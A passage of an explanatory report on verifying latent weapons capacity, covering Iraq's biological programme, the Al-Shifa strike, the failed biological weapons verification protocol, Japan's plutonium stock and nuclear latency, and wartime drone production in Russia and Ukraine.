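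Inspectors had forced Iraq's first admission before Hussein Kamel defected, although he is often credited with exposing Al Hakam. His defection did reveal how much they had missed. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* argues that it showed the limits of even the most intrusive inspections ever carried out in a single country. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war, Iraq admitted in January 1996 that it had assembled bombs at Al Hakam and had intended to fill weapons there. Iraqi workers demolished the plant under UN supervision that May and June.

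### The medicine factory in Khartoum

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed more than 200 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at the group's camps in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The missiles destroyed the factory and killed a night watchman.

American officials said the Al-Shifa factory was involved in making chemical weapons and had links to Osama bin Laden, who had lived in Sudan until 1996. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample a CIA agent had collected near the factory. It contained a chemical used in making the nerve agent VX, and officials said the chemical had no commercial use. They also believed that bin Laden had money in Sudan's military industries and the factory's managers had ties to Iraqi weapons experts.

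Within weeks, much of the American case had proved wrong or doubtful. Officials had said at first that they knew of no medicines made there, but Al-Shifa was one of Sudan's main producers of human and veterinary drugs, and the UN had approved a contract for it to supply Iraq. Foreign diplomats and engineers who had visited described an ordinary factory without special security. Salah Idris, a Saudi businessman, had bought it a few months earlier, apparently without the Americans noticing. Outside chemists said the suspicious chemical could have legitimate uses. It had also been found in a single sample taken outside the fence, which did not prove that anyone had made or stored it inside.

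An American chemist hired by Idris tested the ruins and found no trace of the chemical. In 1999 Washington released about $24 million of Idris's money that it had frozen, rather than defend the freeze in court. The United States opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation. President Clinton and his senior advisers continued to defend the strike. The 9/11 Commission, which questioned them, reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. In 2010 an American appeals court dismissed Idris's claim because it held that judges should not review the decision to strike, so it never ruled on whether the evidence was sound.

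The lack of proof doesn't show that the factory was innocent, since rain or a clean-up could have removed traces. But before attacking, the Americans could have taken more samples, found out who owned the factory, or sent someone to walk around it. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so international inspectors had no right to enter, but Al-Shifa's managers regularly showed visitors round.

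### Iraq again, 2002 to 2003

After Al Hakam, few people outside Iraq believed what its government said about weapons. In September 1997 Iraq submitted what it called a full, final and complete account of its biological programme. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* dismissed it as full of lies and omissions, noting for instance that Iraq had not destroyed certain warheads when or where it claimed. Davis wrote in 1999, months after the inspectors had left Iraq, that UNSCOM had no confidence that the programme was over.

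In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that every main part of Iraq's biological weapons programme was active, and that most of it was larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. They and the British pointed to civilian sites that Iraq had repaired or expanded, including the Al-Dawrah vaccine institute in Baghdad. Officials were reluctant to trust the institute again because the 1994 inspection team had cleared it, and Iraq had later admitted making a biological agent there before the Gulf War.

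The agencies relied heavily on one defector, an Iraqi chemical engineer in Germany whom they code-named Curveball. He described mobile weapons laboratories based at a seed-purification plant. His story sounded plausible partly because he had worked for an engineering centre that designed genuine seed plants as well as production lines for Al Hakam. The Americans did not interview him themselves until a year after the invasion. Satellite photographs showed a wall where he said the trucks drove in and out, but analysts assumed the Iraqis had built it to deceive them.

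UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in less than four months. They visited the seed plant, where they confirmed that the wall existed, and the suspected vaccine and chemical plants. They found no evidence that Iraq had resumed its programmes. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 anyway. Two months later, the CIA announced that two captured trailers were mobile biological weapons plants.

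The American-led coalition sent the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than a thousand people, to find the weapons. In 2004 the group reported that it had found no stockpiles, and no evidence of any plan for a new biological weapons programme after the demolition of Al Hakam. It concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. It found some small undeclared laboratories belonging to the intelligence service, but nothing linking them to military production. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story.

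The Survey Group also judged that Iraq's civilian laboratories and equipment would have let it restart a basic biological programme within a few weeks or months of deciding to. The agencies had seen signs of real latent capacity and mistaken them for work under way. Saddam had made this mistake easier because, although he wanted to be free of sanctions, he also wanted Iran to think he might still have such weapons. His officials had destroyed the weapons secretly and kept poor records, so Iraq could not prove the weapons had been destroyed when it finally wanted people to believe it.

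### Two kinds of error

An inspector or intelligence analyst can miss a cheater or accuse an honest owner. Better evidence reduces both errors, but without it, guarding against one makes the other more likely. After 1995, the greatest embarrassment for people who worked on Iraq was that they had been fooled by a chicken-feed plant, so many started to treat innocent explanations as a sign of deception.

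The danger to honest owners grows when cheating is rare. In an invented example, 1,000 plants could be used for weapons work and ten of them are. A suspicious standard would catch nine cheaters in ten but wrongly accuse one honest owner in ten. A cautious standard would wrongly accuse one honest owner in a hundred but catch only half of the cheaters.

| | Suspicious standard | Cautious standard |
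|---|---|---|
| Cheaters caught | 9 | 5 |
| Cheaters missed | 1 | 5 |
| Honest owners accused | 99 | about 10 |
| Share of the accused who are honest | 92% | about 66% |

Even under the cautious standard, about two thirds of the accused have done nothing wrong. That may be acceptable if an accusation leads to an inspection, but not if it leads to a missile strike.

Nobody knows how often governments miss hidden weapons plants or wrongly suspect civilian ones. Biopreparat, Al Hakam, Al-Shifa and the Iraq judgement of 2002 became famous because governments got them wrong, and there is no similar list of ordinary factories that analysts examined and correctly dismissed. Iraq and the Soviet Union were also not random cases. A country that has cheated before is more likely than most to be cheating again, so it was reasonable to start with a higher suspicion of Iraq in 2002. The agencies went wrong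 by letting that suspicion decide how they interpreted each new piece of evidence, including a wall that they counted against Iraq.

A second, independent source of evidence greatly reduces the risk of a false alarm, because an honest owner is unlikely to fail two unrelated tests by chance. The case against Al Hakam rested on the design of the plant and on import records from foreign companies. In Khartoum the Americans had one soil sample, and much of the case for mobile laboratories came from one man.

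Honest owners can sometimes clear themselves if they get the chance. In March 1994 Russian inspectors visited Evans Medical in Liverpool, which they suspected of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops. With help from government advisers, it gave the inspectors the access they asked for, and the British side concluded that it had answered the Russians' suspicions. It could do this because it had a real product, records and staff who could talk freely. Owners who keep poor records or have legitimate secrets to protect will find it harder.

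### Why nobody inspects

No international body routinely inspects biological plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has a small support unit in Geneva, and governments are supposed to report on relevant laboratories each year. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can veto an investigation.

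Part of the reason is technical. The convention bans organisms and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, so a sample may be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends. Inspectors also can't account for living organisms as they do for plutonium, by measuring how much a country has and checking that none is missing, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity from a very small one. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological agents, in a building full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. That is why modern biotechnology falls into the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

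Yet the chemical industry also makes products that can be used for weapons, and since 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention has had a permanent inspectorate. Governments negotiated hard to protect companies' secrets, and the main American chemical trade association supported the result. So the technical difficulties do not fully explain why there is no similar inspectorate for biological weapons.

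When diplomats wrote the biological convention, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and many Western officials thought biological weapons had too little military value to justify a dispute over inspections. In 1992, after the Cold War, the United Nations convened experts to study possible verification methods from a scientific and technical standpoint. They concluded that a combination of measures could be useful, and in 1995 governments began negotiating a binding protocol. By 2001 they had a draft that would have required declarations from certain facilities, allowed visits to them, and created an organisation to investigate suspected violations.

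In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that diplomats knew Washington disliked the draft, but few expected it to reject the negotiations as well. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheater and would expose trade secrets and biodefence work. They also feared that a cheater could pass an inspection and use the result to create false confidence. The mistaken 1994 report on Al Hakam shows that this was a reasonable worry. But UNSCOM later disproved Iraq's story, which it could not have done without continuing access to Iraq's plants and officials.

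Other motives were harder to defend in public. American drug companies had lobbied against inspections since the Russian visits to Pfizer. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, some of which looked so much like weapons work that experts questioned whether they were legal. Diplomats said that the United States had left the projects out of its yearly declarations. The government presumably did not want to explain them to foreign inspectors.

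Other governments had caused difficulties too. Iran and several developing countries wanted the protocol to weaken export controls on biological equipment, but Western governments refused to give up those controls. Russia still had military laboratories that it would not let outsiders enter. The American refusal suited many of these governments, because they could support inspections in principle without having to accept any.

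Governments tried again in 2022 by setting up a working group on ways to strengthen the convention, including verification. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block agreement. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that it failed to adopt a final report in December 2025. In August 2026 the chair said that delegates had provisionally agreed on 90.6 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but the rest included some of the hardest questions. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification measures. The group meets again in December 2026, before a full review of the convention in 2027. It is closest to creating two new bodies, which would advise on science and promote peaceful cooperation but would not inspect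 laboratories or factories.

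## Japan's plutonium and the option of a nuclear weapon

Japan publishes the size of its plutonium stock every year and lets international inspectors check it. Nobody has shown that the stock is cover for a weapons programme. Other governments dispute only whether Japan keeps the plutonium partly so that it could build weapons later. Specialists call the ability of a country without nuclear weapons to build them "nuclear latency". It is the best-studied kind of latent military capacity, and Japan is the standard example.

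### Why a power industry has plutonium

Most of the uranium in reactor fuel does not split easily, but some of it absorbs neutrons while the reactor runs and turns into plutonium, which makes up about 1 per cent of the used fuel. The rest includes waste so radioactive that anyone handling the fuel needs heavy shielding. A country that only stores its used fuel therefore has a lot of plutonium, but not in a form it can readily use.

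Japan chose to reprocess its used nuclear fuel. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which another factory mixes with uranium to make a new fuel called mixed oxide, or MOX. Separated plutonium is much easier to handle than used fuel, whether for generating electricity or making a bomb.

Japan originally chose to reprocess spent fuel for energy security. It has almost no uranium, and its planners hoped to run fast breeder reactors, which can make more plutonium than they consume. The prototype, Monju, leaked sodium coolant in 1995 and hardly ran again, and in 2016 the government decided to scrap it. Meanwhile, British and French plants had been reprocessing Japanese fuel under contract, so plutonium accumulated while the reactors meant to burn it were never built. Ordinary reactors can burn some of it in mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, but most of Japan's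 reactors shut down after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and only four that use MOX are running now.

*The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) put Japan's stock of separated plutonium at 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, with about 21.7 tonnes in Britain, 12.8 in France and 9.9 in Japan. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, a delivery from France of finished fuel for the Takahama power station raised the amount in Japan by 1.3 tonnes in a year. The increase could look like a build-up, but the total did not change.

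### The plant at Rokkasho

Japan has been building its own large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the northern prefecture of Aomori, since 1993. The owner first expected to finish it in 1997. The plant should now be complete by March 2027, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026), but will recover no plutonium before then. It could recover up to 0.6 tonnes in the following financial year and 1.4 tonnes in the year after.

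The factory that will turn this plutonium into fuel is not due to start production until the 2030 financial year. The operators allow about four years for plutonium to get from reprocessing to a power station. The commission therefore expects the stock to fall to 43.6 tonnes and then rise to as much as 45 tonnes by March 2029, although Japan's policy since 2018 has been to reduce it.

The imbalance could be much larger if Rokkasho ran at full capacity. The plant could separate up to eight tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Japan's Misguided Plutonium Policy*. Takahama, the only power station expected to load any plutonium in the 2026 financial year, will use about 0.7 tonnes. At that rate the existing stock would last 63 years. Acton warned in *A Realistic Approach to Solving Japan's Plutonium Problem* (2015) that Japan would soon produce more plutonium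 than it could use. Rokkasho's delays have postponed the problem, and the commission is asking the companies to match supply to demand.

Rokkasho would look suspicious under Jervis's test, which looks for spending that makes no commercial sense, because fresh uranium fuel is cheaper. But Japan has reasons other than weapons to persist. Power stations are running out of room for used fuel, and Aomori agreed to accept it on the understanding that Rokkasho would reprocess it. If the government gave up, the prefecture could demand that the power companies take their fuel back. Britain and France also kept reprocessing when it made little commercial sense, even though they already had all the plutonium they needed for weapons. A government in a hurry for a weapons option would presumably have finished the plant sooner.

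### What the inspectors check

Japan is a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has therefore promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. It also accepts safeguards, a system of checks run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Plant operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, and inspectors check these accounts by counting fuel assemblies, weighing containers and analysing samples. Seals and cameras help them monitor stores between visits. Inspectors also check that a plant's pipes and rooms match its declared design, since an undeclared pipe could carry material away. Under an additional agreement, they can visit other places to look for undeclared work.

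Japanese inspectors spent 1,954 person-days on such checks in 2025, according to the country's Nuclear Regulation Authority. They spent more than a third of that time on reprocessing plants, although neither Rokkasho nor the old plant at Tokai was operating. The IAEA, working with the Japanese, carried out 89 design checks and 25 of the extra visits. In June 2026 it concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use and said it had found no sign of undeclared activities.

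The IAEA uses a unit called the "significant quantity" to decide how small a loss its inspectors should be able to detect. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for material lost during manufacture. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month.

Plutonium accounts never balance exactly, because measurements are imperfect and powder sticks to equipment. In 2025 Japan's reprocessing plants had 3.2 kilograms less plutonium than their books showed, well under one significant quantity. The uncertainty grows with the amount a plant handles. If Rokkasho separated eight tonnes a year and its measurements were off by 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan reported that 206 kilograms were unaccounted for after 25 years of work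 at Tokai, then cut the figure to 59 kilograms after recalculating. Nobody showed that any had been stolen or diverted, but accounts alone could not have proved that it had, so the agency also relies on cameras, seals and knowledge of how the plant works.

Nuclear safeguards are still far stronger than anything available for biological plants, because plutonium is rare and hard to make unnoticed (advantages that inspectors of robots would mostly lack). But safeguards are meant only to warn other countries, and inspectors cannot stop a government from taking its own plutonium. Any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can also leave openly on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

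### Where the 5,500 warheads come from

According to a December 2026 commentary in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Japan has enough plutonium for about 5,500 nuclear warheads. Arms control groups in the West have long used similar figures. The calculation divides Japan's whole stock of 44,400 kilograms by the IAEA's unit of 8 kilograms, which gives 5,550. The same calculation for only the plutonium held in Japan gives about 1,240.

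| Location at the end of 2025 | Plutonium (kg) | Divided by 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 21,693 | about 2,710 |
| France | 12,788 | about 1,600 |
| Japan: reprocessing plants | 3,781 | about 470 |
| Japan: fuel factory | 3,907 | about 490 |
| Japan: reactors and research sites | 2,224 | about 280 |
| All in Japan | 9,911 | about 1,240 |

Neither total is an estimate of an arsenal. Inspectors use the 8-kilogram unit as a threshold, but the amount a weapon needs depends on its design and its makers' skill. More than three quarters of the stock is in Britain and France, which would be unlikely to return it if Japan announced that it wanted bombs. They return plutonium only as finished fuel in any case. Some of the plutonium in Japan is also in fuel assemblies, which engineers would have to take apart before separating the plutonium again.

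Only about two thirds of the plutonium in Japan consists of isotopes that Japan's accounts list as fissile, a much lower share than in plutonium that governments make for weapons. American officials have said that power-station plutonium can still be used in a weapon, but some Japanese nuclear specialists have doubted that the weapon would be practical. Using this plutonium would at least make a country's first weapon harder to build.

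Dividing by eight also gives an absurd result for the other 201 tonnes of plutonium that Japan has in used fuel, which would come to some 25,000 warheads. The calculation does support the more modest point that even a small fraction of the separated plutonium in Japan would be enough for a sizeable arsenal, so a shortage of plutonium would probably not limit a Japanese weapons programme.

### What civilian industry would not supply

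The later steps in making a bomb have only military uses, so Japan's power companies have no reason to carry them out. The country would need a weapon design and people able to judge whether it would work, a guarded plant to turn fuel material into weapon parts, and facilities to make and test the non-nuclear components. It would also need somewhere to test a complete weapon, or enough confidence to do without a test. Testing would be difficult because Japan is small and crowded and has ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests. Japanese universities and companies do have many of the skills that these steps require.

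Japan would also need a way to deliver a weapon to its target. It builds large solid-fuelled space rockets, and its army is deploying long-range conventional missiles. But unlike a space rocket, which puts its cargo into orbit, a missile has to bring a warhead down through the atmosphere to a chosen point. The armed forces would then have to train crews, guard the weapons and set up a reliable way for the prime minister to give orders.

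Protecting the weapons from attack would be the hardest part. Japan is close to China, Russia and North Korea, and a handful of weapons at known bases might only attract an attack. Britain solved a similar problem by putting all its nuclear missiles on submarines. Japan has no nuclear-powered submarines. Kubota (2026), in the Japanese newspaper *Sekai Nippo*, reports that members of a government expert panel who favored acquiring them said that developing a reactor, building the boats and training the crews would take more than ten years. They wanted the boats for conventional missiles, but their estimate suggests that shipbuilding might be the slowest part of creating a secure Japanese nuclear force.

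### How long would it take?

The shortest estimate comes from Joe Biden, who recalled in a 2016 television interview that he had told Xi Jinping Japan could go nuclear "virtually overnight" (EurAsian Times, 2026). Ten years later, a report by two Chinese research bodies cited the remark as evidence of the danger. Biden gave no assumptions, and he had a reason to make Japan sound close to a bomb because he was trying to persuade Xi to pressure North Korea.

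Robert Windrem of NBC News wrote in 2014 that, by some estimates, Japan had the material and means to produce nuclear weapons within six months. That would be plausible only if engineers used the plutonium already in the country, had done much of the design work beforehand, and needed just a crude device. For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes that separated plutonium could be turned into weapon parts within weeks. But it also assumes that the necessary plants exist, that people have practised the process, and that the non-nuclear parts are ready. The agency uses these figures to decide how often to inspect, not to forecast what any particular country could do.

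The longest of the well-known estimates came from inside the Japanese government. In December 2006, two months after North Korea's first nuclear test, the newspaper *Sankei* reported on an internal study of whether Japan could make its own weapons. The study concluded that a prototype of a small warhead would take at least three to five years, several hundred engineers and 200 to 300 billion yen. It assumed that Japan could not simply use its power-station plutonium and would need new facilities to make a more suitable kind.

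Estimates of how long Japan would need range from six months to five years, mostly because they assume different kinds of weapon. An emergency device made from existing plutonium might take months, while a tested warhead that fits on a missile would take years. The longer estimates are a better guide to conversion time, because a dozen warheads without secure launchers would be closer to Ford's first few bombers than to full production.

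Engineering estimates leave out domestic politics. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011) that too many organisations in Japan, including ministries, power companies and local governments, can now block a change in nuclear policy. The Atomic Energy Basic Act also limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes. A prime minister would probably have to win a public argument before engineers could start, which would warn rivals before the conversion began. A small secret team could avoid some of these obstacles, but not if it needed plutonium from an inspected store.

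The economic costs would also be high. Japan has 213 tonnes of plutonium, most of it still in used fuel. About 150 tonnes of this come under the country's nuclear agreement with the United States, which allows only peaceful use. Japan also imports enriched uranium from the United States and Europe. If those suppliers stopped deliveries, its nuclear power stations would eventually run out of fuel.

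### The paper of 1969

The best documentary evidence that Japanese officials wanted to keep the option open is a foreign ministry paper of September 1969. A committee of senior diplomats wrote it as an outline of Japan's future foreign policy. It recommended that Japan not possess nuclear weapons for the time being, whether or not it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them and take care that other countries did not restrict this potential.

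The newspaper *Mainichi* reported on the paper in 1994, and the ministry released it in 2010. The paper does not support Global Times's claim that it is an undeclared fourth principle, which Japan has followed ever since. The ministry has described it as an internal study, and a study by a committee of diplomats is weak evidence about fifty years of energy policy. Japan signed the treaty five months after the paper was written and ratified it in 1976, accepting the kind of outside restrictions the committee had wanted to avoid. It had also begun planning for reprocessing and breeder reactors in the 1950s, when many countries without weapons programmes hoped to use plutonium as fuel.

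The prime minister's intelligence office commissioned secret studies from a group of scholars, who reported in 1968 and 1970. They thought that Japan could make a small number of nuclear weapons, but that doing so would isolate it diplomatically and would not make it safer.

Still, the idea in the 1969 paper survived. Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who later became prime minister, said in 2011 that Japan did not need nuclear weapons but should keep its reactors because they would let it make a warhead quickly. He called this a tacit nuclear deterrent. The companies that own Japan's plutonium can therefore sincerely intend it for civilian use while some of the politicians who support them see military value in it. Inspections could not show how much each reason influenced the government's decision to keep paying for Rokkasho.

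### Does the option itself protect a country?

Ishiba was describing an idea that scholars had discussed for decades. In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell proposed that countries could give up their nuclear weapons and rely on their ability to rebuild them. *Influence without Arms* (2024), by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, makes the fullest case that something like this already works. Fuhrmann suggests that a country without nuclear weapons can deter a rival in three ways. It can threaten to build them if the rival becomes more hostile, or to retaliate later, once it has built some. The rival may also hold back because it is unsure whether the country already has a few.

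Fuhrmann uses case studies and statistics on countries that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium. He concludes that this ability, known as nuclear latency, can strengthen deterrence and increase a country's influence, but can also cause arms races and attacks. The benefits are greatest when rivals do not think the country is racing for a bomb. Rivals who do think so may strike while they still can, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

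In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe focuses more on coercion than deterrence, asking when a country can win concessions by threatening to build nuclear weapons. The country has to convince others both that it will go ahead if it gets nothing and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. A country with little nuclear industry cannot make the threat convincing, while one that can already produce plenty of bomb material has trouble making the promise to stop convincing, because it could quickly break it. Volpe therefore expects such threats to work best around the point when a country is becoming able to produce the material.

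Japan is one of his cases, and events in the 1960s show how such bargaining can work between allies. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Prime Minister Eisaku Satō privately told the Americans that if China had nuclear weapons, Japan should have them too, though he knew that the Japanese public disagreed. In January 1965 President Johnson assured him that the United States would defend Japan. Satō may have meant what he said or may have been bargaining, but the Americans had reason to offer the assurance either way.

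Critics doubt that latency gives dependable protection. *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), by Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark, emphasised that latency brings benefits but also burdens, including pressure from other governments. Thomas Schelling, an economist known for his work on deterrence, had argued more generally in 2009 that if countries replaced their arsenals with plans to rebuild them, every serious crisis could start a race to rebuild first, and each side would have a reason to bomb the other's plants. A latent deterrent's factories are vulnerable during the time it takes to build the weapons.

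The record is hard to interpret because few countries have had nuclear latency, and several of them are American allies. No country has invaded Japan since 1945, but Japan has a large navy and hosts tens of thousands of American troops, so its plutonium may not be a reason. Iran had latency without such an ally, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants. Iran had given its rivals reason to suspect a weapons programme, so the attack fits both Fuhrmann's warning and the critics' doubts. These cases suggest that latency is safest for countries that already have other protection, which limits how much protection it can add.

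Rivals may also respond by building more reprocessing capacity themselves. The Arms Control Association noted that South Korea, North Korea and China had all cited Japan's plutonium as grounds for starting or expanding their own reprocessing. Japan's plutonium may have been an excuse, since North Korea in particular had other reasons to reprocess.

### The three non-nuclear principles in 2025 and 2026

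In 1967 Satō told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow anyone to bring them into the country. Only the first two principles concern weapons made from Japan's own plutonium. Recent debate is mostly about the third, which affects American weapons.

The third principle has never been as clear as it sounds. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site summarising a report in *Sankei*, says the Americans took it to cover stationing nuclear weapons in Japan but not visits by ships carrying them, and that Japanese governments tacitly accepted this during the Cold War. In 2010 Katsuya Okada, then foreign minister, said that if Japan could not be defended without such a visit, the government of the day would have to decide whether to allow it and explain its decision to the public. Later governments have kept to that position.

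The question became more urgent when Sanae Takaichi, who had long considered the third principle unrealistic, became prime minister in October 2025. It also became more urgent because the United States is developing a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, which it expects to deploy after 2032. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026), relaying a report in *Mainichi*, noted that submarines carrying the missile could call at the American base in Yokosuka. Xinhua is China's state news agency, but much of its coverage of this debate repeats Japanese newspaper reports.

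In December 2025 an unnamed senior member of the administration suggested to reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons of its own, according to The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear debate unnerves proponents of pacifism* (2026). The remark caused an outcry. In July 2026 the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, called for a discussion "without a taboo". Yet in August the leader of the Japan Innovation Party, the junior partner in Takaichi's coalition and the keenest on change, said that Japan should still not possess or produce nuclear weapons. He wanted to discuss only the ban on bringing them into the country.

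Takaichi has been careful about what she promises. In August she told survivors of the Hiroshima bomb that Japan "currently" adhered to the three principles, and one of them complained that she had said nothing about the future. In October she told parliament that the government still upheld them but that there was "still room for discussion" about the wording, according to Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026). Most voters seem to want no change. In a poll published that summer, 76 per cent supported keeping the principles and 77 per cent opposed stationing US nuclear weapons in Japan under a sharing arrangement, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japanese authorities to stop playing with fire* (2026).

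China's government treats the debate as a step towards a Japanese bomb. Its foreign ministry says Japan has no right even to discuss possessing nuclear weapons, because it promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them, according to The Standard's *China urges Japan to abide by Three Non-Nuclear Principles*. The treaty forbids Japan to acquire the weapons while it remains a member, but it does not forbid politicians to discuss them. A defence ministry spokesman called Japan's nuclear ambition a "red line", according to People's Daily's *China says Japan's nuclear ambition is "red line that should never be crossed"* (2026).

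The January 2026 Chinese report also says that Japan's plutonium far exceeds its civilian needs, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Japan's Right-Wing Forces a Threat to World Peace* (2026). This is true of near-term needs, because Japanese reactors now burn little plutonium. Japan's government answers that every tonne has a planned use as fuel and is open to inspection. It thinks the stock in Europe is unlikely to cause concern, because that plutonium is to return to Japan only as fuel. China discloses less about its own plutonium. In the Cabinet Office's list of nine countries' civilian plutonium at the end of 2024, the entry for China reads "Unreported".

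Takaichi's government is using a revision of three security documents to settle the wording. The documents are the National Security Strategy, a defence strategy and a plan for buying equipment. The National Security Strategy currently says that Japan will keep to the three principles. The Jiji news agency reported in *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) that in November 2026 the government was leaning towards keeping the principles and adding an exception based on Okada's statement. According to the Hong Kong news site HK01, Kyodo described a draft later that month that included the exception and proposed to start studying nuclear-powered submarines.

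The government was also thinking of removing a mention of the principles from its rules on arms exports. Xinhua's *Japanese gov't eyes removing reference to non-nuclear principles from arms export document* (2026) reported that even some in the ruling party feared the removal would look as if Japan took the principles lightly.

On 2 December Kubota said the drafting was in its final stage, and the government hoped to approve the documents in late December. The exception under discussion would let American nuclear weapons into Japan in an emergency but keep the bans on possession and production. It might weaken the case for a Japanese bomb if it made American protection more convincing. North Korea's state news agency called the exception proof that Japan was trying to become a nuclear-armed state, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. The site pointed out that Japan had made no such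 decision.

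## Car plants and drone factories since 2022

A small attack drone is far easier to make than a nuclear weapon. Its motors, batteries and cameras are ordinary commercial goods, and a few people can assemble it on a workbench. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both countries have made drones in enormous numbers, mostly without help from car makers. Western governments have asked car companies to make drones, missile parts and military vehicles. By the end of November 2026, the companies had announced many such projects but had delivered little.

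### Russia's drone plants

In July 2023 Russian state television showed the drone maker Zala Aero working in a former shopping centre in Izhevsk. Shopping centres suit light assembly because they have large open floors, loading bays and plenty of electricity.

Russia's best-known drone factory is at Alabuga, a special economic zone in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The government created the zone in the 2000s to attract civilian manufacturers, and Ford's Russian joint venture built vans there. Around the start of 2023 the zone's managers agreed with Iran to make the Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that carries about 50 kilograms of explosive. In August 2023 the *Washington Post* described leaked planning documents with a target of 6,000 drones by the summer of 2025. Workers would first assemble Iranian kits, then make the airframes, and finally build the drones with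 little Iranian help. The planners called the drones "boats" and the explosives "bumpers", much as the German army had called its tanks tractors.

This civil cover did not last long. The American government published a satellite image of the site in June 2023. The managers also needed workers, so they recruited students from a local technical college and advertised abroad for young women, many of them African. Some of the women told the Associated Press in 2024 that they had not known they would be making weapons. In April 2024 Ukraine attacked the zone with a light sports aircraft converted to fly without a pilot, and hit a workers' hostel. By July 2025 the Russian authorities had evidently given up on secrecy, because the defence ministry's television channel broadcast a film from inside the plant.

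The output figures come from people with reasons to exaggerate. A Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN that Alabuga made 2,738 drones in 2023 and 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024. In the 2025 film, the plant's director claimed to be making nine times as many as originally planned, but did not say over what period. Russia's drone launches provide a partial check. Ukraine's air force counted about 6,300 long-range drones in July 2025, though this count also comes from one side and includes cheap decoys and drones from other factories. Russia could not have kept up such attacks unless its factories were making thousands of drones a month, so the growth is much better established than any single figure.

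If the figure for 2023 is roughly right, Alabuga was producing drones in quantity within a year of the agreement. It could do so because Iran supplied a finished design and, at first, the parts. The managers mainly had to provide buildings and workers.

### Ukraine's workshops

Ukrainian firms assemble drones in basements, rented offices and small industrial units, and volunteers have made them in their flats. The most common type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which costs a few hundred dollars. A pilot steers it through video goggles and usually crashes it into the target. Because the work is spread out, a missile that destroys one workshop barely affects national output. But quality varies, and the army has to cope with many different designs.

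Ukrainian officials said that the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024. In July 2026, President Zelenskiy said that it would make 10 million that year (Loeve and Guillaume, 2026, *France's drone production shifts from policy ambition to factory floor*, Reuters). The same report notes that some of Ukraine's hundreds of drone makers can produce more than the military can buy. Capacity figures will therefore be higher than delivery figures, and officials don't always make clear which they mean. Nobody outside Ukraine has audited either. Still, drones now cause most of the deaths at the front, which would be hard to explain if the true number were in the tens of thousands.

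### Why a small drone is hard to classify

An FPV drone scores low on all four attributes that Vaynman and Volpe use to judge distinguishability. It has the same frame, motors and flight controller as hobbyists' racing drones, and its maker uses the same soldering irons and suppliers. Soldiers carry it in a van or a backpack, so it has no recognisable base. Converting it takes minutes because it only needs an explosive charge and a detonator. Ukrainian soldiers often attach these themselves near the front, so a workshop may never handle a military-only part, and an inspector could learn more from the workshop's orders than from its products.

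The war has made some small drones easier to distinguish from civilian models. Both armies now fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, because a jammer cannot cut the link to the pilot. Few hobbyists need ten kilometres of cable, so these drones are harder to pass off as civilian. Larger attack drones are even easier to identify as military. A Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms and cannot land, so Russia could not plausibly have called it a civilian product, although it could disguise the plant that made it.

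### Parts from China

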